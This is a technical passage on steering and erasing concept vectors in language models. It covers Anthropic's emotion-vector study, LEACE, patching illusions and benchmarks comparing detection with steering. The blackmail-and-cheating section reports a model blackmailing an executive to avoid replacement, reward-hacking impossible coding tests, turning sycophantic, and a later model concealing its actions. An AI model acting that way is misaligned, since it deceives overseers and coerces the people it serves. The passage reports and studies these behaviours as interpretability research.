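It is less certain that the vectors represent emotion rather than an instruction about style, because the instructions name the emotion. A linear probe could tell the six emotions' vectors apart perfectly at the model's first layer, where they may reflect little more than the word "anger" or "fear" in the instruction. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* argues in its summary for the ICML 2026 conference that differences in the activations must come from the emotion mechanism, because the event descriptions contain no emotion words, but this does not rule out an effect of the emotion words in the instructions.

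In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the vectors to the stream worked more than 92 per cent of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5 per cent for the four negative emotions. The model expressed each of the six emotions in at least 84 per cent of replies when told to. Wang and colleagues suspect that its safety training blocks the negative vectors, but they didn't test this against simpler explanations, such as a poor choice of layers or strength.

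## Adding and removing concept vectors

Researchers can change a model's output by editing its activations along chosen directions, as they did when they exchanged "spider" for "ant" and when they added a vector for anger. There are several ways to make such edits, and the method affects what a result means.

### Four edits with one vector

Let a be an activation vector and d a concept vector of length 1. The dot product a · d is the activation's component along d. For a = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 2.6.

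| Edit | Formula | Result in the example | New component along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of the vector | a + αd | (4.2, 2.6) for α = 2 | 4.6 |
| Project the vector out | a − (a · d)d | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Set the component to a fixed value c | a + (c − a · d)d | (2.04, −0.28) for c = 1 | 1 |
| Patch in the component from another input's activation a′ | a + (a′ · d − a · d)d | (3.24, 1.32) for a′ = (1, 3) | 3 |

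All four edits move the activation along d and leave the part perpendicular to d unchanged. Adding a multiple of d moves every activation by the same amount, so an input that had more of the concept than another still has more afterwards. Projecting out d, or setting a fixed value as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate feature, gives every input the same component along d, which erases their differences in that direction. Patching uses a value the network produced for a real input, which keeps the component within its normal range.

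Projecting a vector out removes the concept only if a component of zero means that the concept is absent. Suppose the component along a vector for French is about 5 on French text and about 3 on English text. Projection sets it to zero, which is lower than on any English text, so the edit may act like strong steering away from French. Setting the component to a typical value instead avoids this. In a post on gender directions, Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, adds back the median component after the projection.

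The effect also depends on how many layers the researcher edits. If a researcher projects a vector out at layer 10, layer 11 can write the concept back into the residual stream, so researchers who want to keep it out often repeat the projection at every later layer. Added vectors accumulate because the stream carries each one forward. By the last of ten layers, adding the same vector at each can produce a shift up to ten times as large as adding it at one, or more if later layers amplify it.

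### Choosing the strength and a control

A multiple such as α = 5 is hard to interpret unless you know the typical length of the activations, which might be 10 in one layer and 200 in another. Many researchers therefore give the strength as a fraction of that length. For example, at strength 0.1 in a layer where activations have an average length of 50, they add a vector of length 5.

If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, strength 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees and strength 0.5 by about 27 degrees. Strong steering also weakens the activation's original content, because the normalisation before the next layer scales the lengthened activation back down. The original content shrinks to 89 per cent of its size at strength 0.5 and to 45 per cent at strength 2.

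Adding a vector this large can change the output whatever its direction, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer in 20 per cent of runs, and adding a vector for fear raises this to 50 per cent. If random vectors also raise it to about 50 per cent, the change comes from disturbing the model rather than from the fear vector's direction. If the rate stays at 20 per cent with random vectors, the increase depends on the fear vector's direction.

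Vectors for unrelated concepts are a stricter control than random vectors, because later layers may respond more strongly to any direction the model uses, as they did to J-lens vectors. Reversing the vector's sign is also a useful check, because general damage would usually change the behaviour in the same way whether the researcher adds the vector or subtracts it.

### Computing 171 emotion vectors

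In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used these vectors both to read the model's activations and to change its behaviour.

1. Have Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence". This gives 205,200 stories. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
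2. Run each story through the model and average its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average these results over all the stories for one emotion, and subtract the average over all emotions.
4. Run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, and find the principal components that explain half of the variance in their activations. Project these components out of every emotion vector.

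If ā is the average for "sad", ā_all is the average over all emotions, and u₁, u₂, … are the neutral components, each of length 1, the vector is

v = (ā − ā_all) − Σₖ ((ā − ā_all) · uₖ)uₖ

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes what the stories have in common, including that each is about somebody's feelings. The vector for "sad" therefore describes how sadness differs from the average emotion rather than from having no emotion. The neutral components capture variation in activations that is unrelated to feelings. Removing them made the readings less noisy, but the main findings also held without this step. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

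### Checking what the vectors respond to

Multiplying each emotion vector by the unembedding matrix gave words that fit the emotion. The vector for "desperate" promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the vector for "sad" promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely". In a large collection of other documents, the passages with the highest readings for each vector illustrated the matching emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues also checked that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. They wrote a prompt in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" just before the model's reply rose and the reading for "calm" fell. In another version, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the reading for "terrified" in late layers, even though the user said they felt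 great and asked for more pills.

These readings follow the emotion relevant at each point in the text and do not seem to track a lasting mood of the assistant. When the user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply, the readings during the reply correlated more strongly with those on the colon just before it (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). The model also represented the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's along nearly perpendicular directions, regardless of which speaker was the assistant.

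The researchers trained a separate classifier to look for a lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little emotion. They concluded that it may have picked up quirks of its training data. Its accuracy on held-out examples did not show that it could detect lasting emotions in other text, because those examples came from the same artificial dialogues.

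Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, an open model without assistant training. In both models, the main axis along which the emotion vectors differ runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Positions on this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. The axis from low to high intensity matched human ratings about as well in Gemma as in Claude, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

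This supports the claim that the vectors are arranged meaningfully, but much of that arrangement already existed in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. Similar words have similar embeddings, so the arrangement alone is weak evidence that a model works out how a character feels. Hollowell also used stories written by Claude and did not test steering. When he looked at the single token with the highest reading for each vector, at least 52 per cent of these tokens expressed no concept by themselves, which is a good reason to look at whole passages when naming a vector.

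### Changing which activities a model prefers

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from defrauding elderly people to being trusted with something important to someone. They asked the model to choose between each pair of activities, in both orders, and compared the logits for the answers "A" and "B". From these 4,032 choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, a rating first used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to 10 to 1 odds of being chosen.

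Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). To test whether the vectors influence the scores, the researchers divided the activities into two groups of 32 and steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its middle layers, at strength 0.5, on the tokens of one group.

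Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, while adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time against an equal rival would win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Vectors whose readings had correlated more strongly with preference also changed preference more when used for steering, and in the same direction. The correlation between the two measures was 0.85 across the 35 vectors.

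The pattern across many vectors is stronger evidence than the two extreme cases. If steering only disrupted the model, the size and sign of each effect would probably not match the earlier correlations. But strength 0.5 is high enough to distort how the model interprets an activity. In a separate test, the researchers asked it to describe helping to defraud the elderly. With the "blissful" vector added at strength 0.3, the model called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At strength 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and instead described making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in Elo scores may therefore have occurred because the model was no longer judging the same activity.

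### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on harmful behaviour used much weaker steering. In one, the model played an email assistant named Alex, which learns that the company is about to replace it with another system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test. In the other experiment, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It could admit failure, or cheat with code that passes the tests but doesn't work for every list. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking.

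| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These percentages come from one blackmail scenario and one coding task. Across seven impossible coding tasks, steering along the "desperate" vector raised reward hacking from about 5 per cent at strength −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1. Steering along the "calm" vector lowered it from about 65 to about 10 per cent over the same range. Most of the tasks showed the same trend, though the model cheated more often on some than on others.

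Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results. The vectors could also change the model's behavior without making its writing more emotional. After steering towards "desperate", the model often reasoned in a composed way while writing code that checked ten numbers in the list and assumed the rest followed the same pattern. Steering away from "calm" also produced cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In the blackmail scenario, steering towards "desperate" made the written reasoning more frantic, and part of the effect may have come from that text influencing what the model wrote next.

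Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend only on whether an emotion was pleasant. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. When the researchers added "angry", blackmail peaked at strength 0.025 and fell at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model was more likely to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

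At high strengths of "angry", the model blackmailed less but often emailed the whole company instead, which the evaluation didn't count as blackmail. It also often did this under strong steering away from "calm". A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate could mistake this switch from one harmful act to another for an improvement.

Adding the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Adding "happy" or "loving" also made it more sycophantic. Subtracting these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. The unmodified model politely suggested coincidence. With "loving" added at strength 0.1, it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. With "calm" subtracted, it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

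Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests monitoring these vectors as an early warning of misbehaviour. The results give some support for this, since the "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing the coding tests. But a useful monitor would also need few false alarms. The vector may be highly active only because the text is about a desperate person, as happened when the model processed the executive's pleas to keep the affair secret.

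### Desperation or a desperate situation?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that details of the stories probably still affect their vectors, and that many other representations must contribute to behaviour as complex as blackmail. They also say the results don't show that the model feels anything. By "functional emotions" they mean patterns of behaviour modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion, which the model produces through internal representations of emotion concepts.

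Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether emotion is the right description even in this limited sense. The vector for "desperate" might instead represent a situation, such as having few options and little time. Desperate characters are usually in such situations, so stories about them would give much the same vector whether it represented the emotion or the situation.

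Using the same 100 topics for every emotion only partly addresses this, because the stories add their own circumstances. One topic is about finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the published story for "desperate", the man's rent cheque has bounced and his phone no longer works, while in the story for "happy", the man has been whistling since he left home. The difference between the activations for these stories could reflect the men's finances as well as their feelings. When the researchers steered the model and asked what had just happened, it didn't invent events from the stories. This is evidence against the vectors encoding specific plots, but they could still encode something more general, such as being trapped.

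Peiris bases part of the argument on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, but desperation, a negative emotion, rose before reward hacking. Vectors for being paranoid and a perfectionist had similar effects, although perfectionism is a personality trait. Peiris argues that situations explain all of these results more simply, since both vectors could put the model in a context that calls for care.

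Two negative emotions can lead to different actions, as anger and fear do in people, so the apparent conflict between the emotions is not a strong objection. Peiris replies that this makes the emotional explanation hard to refute, but the alternative is equally hard to refute unless somebody specifies in advance which situations lead to which behaviour. In the coding tasks, steering with "desperate" sharply increased cheating, while the tone often stayed composed. This is closer to the reverse of Peiris's claim that the steering changed the tone of the output but not the outcome.

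To help settle the question, Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had described these episodes using sparse-autoencoder features for concealment, but hadn't reported emotion readings. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss this kind of behaviour. But that result wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents in the coding tasks. A more direct test would use stories that keep the situation the same and change only how the character feels about it.

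### Why the same vector works on some inputs and not others

An average effect can hide large differences between inputs. If steering moves the logits towards an answer by 3 on half of the prompts and away from it by 1 on the other half, the average is a shift of 1 towards the answer. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, even inputs similar to those used to compute it. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the questions. Many vectors worked well with new prompts, but some failed after reasonable changes in wording.

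Steering can change the logits by the same amount on every input and still change the output probabilities by different amounts. Suppose it raises the logit for "yes" by 2 relative to "no", the only other possible answer. If the two answers were equally likely before steering, the probability of "yes" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If the logit for "no" was 6 higher, the probability of "yes" rises only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Reporting the change in logits as well as the change in behaviour helps to distinguish a vector with a consistent effect from one that works on only some inputs.

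Increasing the strength to change the output on inputs that weaker steering doesn't affect can make the output worse on other inputs. As with the description of fraud, a model under strong steering may stop answering the question, and even stronger steering often leads to repetition or nonsense. A judge who only checks whether a reply mentions happiness would count such replies as successes. A fair evaluation also measures whether the reply is fluent and relevant to the prompt.

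### Concepts that only seemed unsteerable

The token and layer used to compute a vector can determine whether steering works at all. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, February 2026) examined this with 512 concepts, including fears, moods, kinds of expert, well-defined personas and love of particular places.

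To get a vector for the fear of marriage, researchers collected 400 statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and prompted the model to comment on each. In half of the prompts, they first told the model to act as someone afraid of marriage. They then trained a second model to tell the activations of the two groups apart. The concept vector was the direction that most affected the second model's predictions.

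Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which tell the model to begin its reply: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four can carry information about the instruction at the start of the prompt. Vectors computed from the closing marker, as in earlier work, could steer Llama 3.1 8B successfully for only about 10 per cent of fears, compared with about 75 per cent for vectors computed from the opening marker. For moods, the closing marker worked better, succeeding for 99 per cent of them, compared with 73 per cent for the opening marker.

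Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore used the model's attention weights to choose the token. Attention layers assign a weight to each earlier token when they copy information from it. At each layer, the researchers took the token that gave the most weight to the instruction about the concept, assuming that this token would contain the most information about the concept. With this method they could steer 78.2 per cent of all 512 concepts, compared with 49.3 per cent when they used the closing marker at every layer. The best single token, the opening marker, would have reached 61.3 per cent, so choosing the token separately at each layer accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain. For fears, the opening marker was slightly better than the automatic choice.

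The researchers further improved the method by changing the labels. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should strongly affect the reply to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly affect the reply to "What color is the sky?". Ordinary labels treat both prompts as equally good examples. The researchers replaced the label of 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, so prompts where this attention was low had little influence on the vector. With these labels, they could steer more than 90 per cent of the concepts.

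They used the same attention weights to choose which layers to steer. For each layer, they counted how often the chosen token gave the instruction more weight than chance would explain, then ranked the layers by this count. In a test with 25 concepts, steering the highest-ranked layers worked for many more concepts than steering the lowest-ranked ones. But in Llama 3.1 8B, steering every layer they considered worked best. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, steering about half of the layers worked about as well as the best setting, which used around 70. The high-ranking layers were in the middle of the smaller model but mostly towards the front of the larger one, so knowing which layers work in one model doesn't help much in choosing them for another.

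These results make it hard to interpret a failure to steer. If one vector for the fear of marriage has no effect, the model may still represent the fear along a direction that a different token would reveal. A success can also mislead, because someone who tries many tokens, layers and strengths will find a combination that looks good by luck on a few prompts. The final choice therefore needs testing on prompts not used in the search.

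Editing a layer where a concept is easy to detect may have little effect on the output. In the emotion study, readings for "blissful" and "hostile" correlated with the model's preferences about equally well in most layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. The model may use an activity's emotion to make its choice in those layers, so changing the activations on the activity's tokens in later layers would have little effect on it.

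### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Projecting out one vector may not remove the concept, since a new classifier may find it along another direction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can find the concept if and only if the average activation is the same with and without it. The paper is named after their method, least-squares concept erasure.

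A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so two groups with the same average activation also have the same average score. Under a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, giving every input that average score does at least as well as the classifier, because spreading scores around their average cannot reduce the expected loss. If the average activations differ, a small weight along their difference is enough to beat a constant score.

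"Chance" here refers to the loss. Accuracy can still be slightly misleading, because two groups of scores can have the same average but different distributions. If the scores are −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 1, 1 and −2 in the other, both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies two-thirds of the inputs correctly. Logistic regression would not find this classifier, because the classifier's loss is no lower than the loss from a constant score.

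Many edits make the averages equal, including projecting out the mean difference. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula is

a_new = a − [w · (a − μ) / (w · m)] m

where m is the mean difference, w is the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹m and μ is the average activation over all inputs. The filter w measures how much of the concept to remove, and the pattern m is the direction along which to remove it.

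In the earlier example of filters and patterns, the averages were (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 0) with it, and the discriminant was (2, −2). If the groups are equal in size, μ is (1, 0). For the activation (3, 1), the fraction in the formula is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so LEACE subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (2, 1). LEACE moves both group averages to (1, 0), with an average squared change of 2. Resetting the first neuron to its average would also make the group averages equal, but the average squared change would be 3. Projecting out the discriminant would leave the group averages differing by (1, 1), so a new classifier could still detect the concept.

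A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept after LEACE. Suppose inputs with the concept give the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and inputs without it give (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear and could use this, so a model that behaves the same after LEACE may still be using the concept.

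Erasing a concept from the activations also doesn't always change behaviour as intended. Fabien reports that removing a gender direction didn't consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests. These tests may depend on information about jobs or names that isn't part of the gender direction.

### When a patch takes the wrong route

Patching seems to avoid some of these problems because it tests for a specific change in the output. Fabien compared pairs of phrases such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If one direction contains all the gender information the model uses, copying only the component along that direction from the first phrase's activations into the second's should make the model continue the second phrase as if it were the first.

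Fabien used gradient descent to find the direction that made this work best. The direction also worked fairly well on French sentences, although the training phrases were all English. A direction that contained information besides gender could score just as well, so he also measured how the one he found affected sentences about politics and facts. He later became less enthusiastic about the method. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, while removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well.

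Searching for a direction that makes patching succeed carries another risk. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues showed that such a direction can change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a network has three neurons, with activations (x, 0, x) for an input x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though the output would change if it were not.

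The inputs 1 and −1 give activations (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). Their components along (1, 1, 0)/√2 differ by 2/√2, so patching this component from the first activation into the second adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, as it would be for the input 1. Patching the third neuron would have the same result, but only the third neuron carries the information that the network normally uses. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output because it turns a difference in the first neuron, which later layers ignore, into activity in the second, which is otherwise 0.

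Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 Small when it had to name the right person in a sentence, and in GPT-2 XL when it recalled facts. Researchers can check for the problem by deleting the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeating the patch. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero for both inputs, so the patch no longer does anything.

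Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree with much of this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept as correct. They attribute the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. A concept's natural shift in the activations often includes some part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part is not enough to dismiss a direction.

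The two sides therefore disagree about how often the problem occurs in practice, but the three-neuron network shows that it can occur. A successful patch is more convincing if the part of the direction that affects the output also varies between ordinary inputs. It is even more convincing if the direction was found with a method that doesn't optimize for the patch's success, such as the mean difference.

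## Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

Researchers often steer a model with a vector they computed to detect a concept. This can work badly because a detector can use anything correlated with the concept, while steering depends on how later layers respond to the changed activations.

In the earlier two-neuron example of filters and patterns, the concept raises only the first neuron, but the best detector points along (1, −1) because subtracting the second neuron cancels some noise. Suppose later layers read the concept from the first neuron, and raising the second neuron makes the output more polite. A step of length 1 along the mean difference, (1, 0), raises the first neuron by 1. A step of the same length along the detector, (0.71, −0.71), raises it by only 0.71 and also lowers the second neuron, which makes the output less polite.

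A detector can also pick up information at a layer where changing it has little effect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.94 at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. When they steered the model with a mean difference scaled to a tenth of the activation's length, the effect on its preference for true answers was about 40 times smaller at layer 28 than at layer 10. For sentiment, the effect was larger at layer 28 than at layer 10, perhaps because a sentiment vector can promote words such as "great" directly.

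### From the best detector to the mean difference

In their main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker compared many directions that lie between a good detector and the mean difference m. They computed

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

and scaled it to length 1. Σ is the covariance within the groups, and λ is the constant that ridge regression adds to each neuron's variance. As λ grows, w turns from the discriminant towards the mean difference, as in the two-neuron example. Activations in Gemma are vastly larger than in Llama, so the researchers expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance of a neuron within the groups. They tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

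The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used 817 questions with lists of true and false answers, and measured how much steering favoured the true answer over the false answer with the highest probability. For sentiment, they used 2,000 restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. They cut each test review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from eight negative words, such as "terrible", to eight positive ones.

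Pushing harder along a direction usually has a larger effect on both the concept and everything else. To compare directions fairly, the researchers measured how much each one changed the model's next-token predictions after 200 unrelated sentences. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same, and compared all directions at the strengths that gave the same small divergence, around 0.002. Changing the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 53% and 47% gives about the same divergence.

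Detection worked best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. The table gives steering effects as percentages of the mean difference's effect. For the last two columns, the researchers chose the best direction on half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

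| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

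In the original experiment, the researchers computed the sentiment vectors from up to 120 words of each review but steered with prompts of only 24 words. When they used the same kind of prompt for both, intermediate directions lost most of their 27 to 56 per cent advantage over the mean difference for sentiment. The 187 per cent advantage for truthfulness in Gemma mainly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell by two-thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. These results give little reason to prefer any particular intermediate direction to the mean difference.

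The researchers could predict much of this from geometry, by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The vectors at the detector end had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them as along the mean difference before reaching the limit on side effects. A vector with a similarity of 0.3, pushed 1.4 times as hard, would have 0.3 × 1.4 = 42 per cent of the mean difference's effect. With this calculation, the researchers correctly predicted where the best steering directions lay for both concepts in all three models. It underestimated some effects, especially in Gemma, so other parts of the push must also matter.

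The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detectors did, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't make true answers more likely. This is strong evidence that the best directions for detection and steering differ for these two concepts. But the researchers measured side effects only on neutral sentences, so directions with equal side effects there may still disrupt answers to the actual questions by different amounts.

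### Carrying vectors from one model to another

Two models have different neurons, so a vector from one has no direct meaning in the other. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts. Because a steering vector is a displacement, they multiplied it by the map from the first model to the second. A probe assigns scores to activations, so they used the map from the second model to the first, which is equivalent to converting the second model's activations into the first model's and applying the original probe.

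The carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. For example, if the second model's own probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the carried probe has 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40 / 0.46 = 87 per cent, since chance is 0.50. Carried mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases (two concepts, each tested on six ordered pairs of models), the mean difference kept a smaller percentage than the probe did.

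Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under the rules the researchers had set in advance, mostly because steering kept between 50 and 80 per cent of its effect. The comparison also favours probes, because an AUC close to 1 can hide a substantial loss of separation between the groups. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, still more than steering in nine cases. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which were less accurate on texts about the concepts than on neutral ones. The models may be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed, but three models are too few to establish this.

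### Two rankings of the same methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which simple methods detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders, also tests steering. It uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of autoencoder features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training examples per concept. A separate language model wrote the half that contain the concept, and the Gemma model to be steered wrote the other half. The detection test included difficult negative examples, in which a word related to the concept appears with a different meaning.

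In the steering test, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction while including the concept in its answer. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, the answer's relevance to the instruction, and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the instruction therefore gets 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on five instructions per concept and tested it on five others.

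| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best finetuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Gradient-trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

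The mean difference and the linear probe detected the concept equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept in the training examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914. The synthetic texts evidently contain many words that reveal the concept, so a vector can score well on detection by picking up those words and still have little effect on what the model writes. This may explain some of the gap between detection and steering performance.

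Training a vector on the output doesn't guarantee good steering either. The gradient-trained vector came last on the benchmark, even though its training made texts with the concept more likely. Wu and colleagues scaled the other learned vectors to length 1, but left this one at its trained length because it was otherwise hard to steer with. Its low score may therefore partly reflect how the benchmark sets steering strength.

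AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, a method that trains one vector w for both detection and steering. It measures the concept at each token as max(0, w · a), where a is the token's activation vector. To steer, it multiplies w by the average of the k highest readings in the text and adds the result to the activations at every token. Training makes texts with the concept more likely under this edit and penalises readings outside the top k. The trained vector detected concepts about as well as the mean difference and steered much better, so one vector can be reasonably good at both tasks if it is trained for both.

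Prompting was still the best way to get a concept into an answer, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was much larger on the 9B model than on the 2B. The test covers only two small models from one family, and the autoencoder labels tend to describe particular words rather than abstract ideas. Prompting for a topic is also easy, so the ranking may not hold for behaviour that a prompt can't easily control.

### Attention heads that carry a concept and heads that drive a task

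The separation between detection and steering also appears without a trained classifier. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. For example, after "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model should give an opposite of "clean". The researchers presented each of seven relations, including opposites, cause and effect, and past tense, in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions, with 50 prompts per format. They then ranked the attention heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways.

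The first ranking ordered heads by causal effect. The researchers broke the pattern in the prompt, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Adding up the outputs of the highest-ranked heads gives a function vector, which earlier studies had often treated as a representation of the task's concept.

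The second ranking was by consistency. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and ranked the head highly if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs a concept vector. This is a narrower use of the term, so "invariant vector" is a less confusing name.

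The two lists of the top five heads shared no heads in any of the four models. The top-20 lists shared at most four, and the top-100 lists shared between 6 and 39. Two unrelated rankings of so many heads would also share few of their top 20, so the small overlap there doesn't mean that causal heads tend not to encode concepts. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, which suggests that they encode the format as well as the relation.

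To test steering, the researchers mixed examples of one relation with English-to-French translations. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49 per cent of its probability to the start of a French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". They then added vectors for opposites. A function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket. Invariant vectors from the same three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

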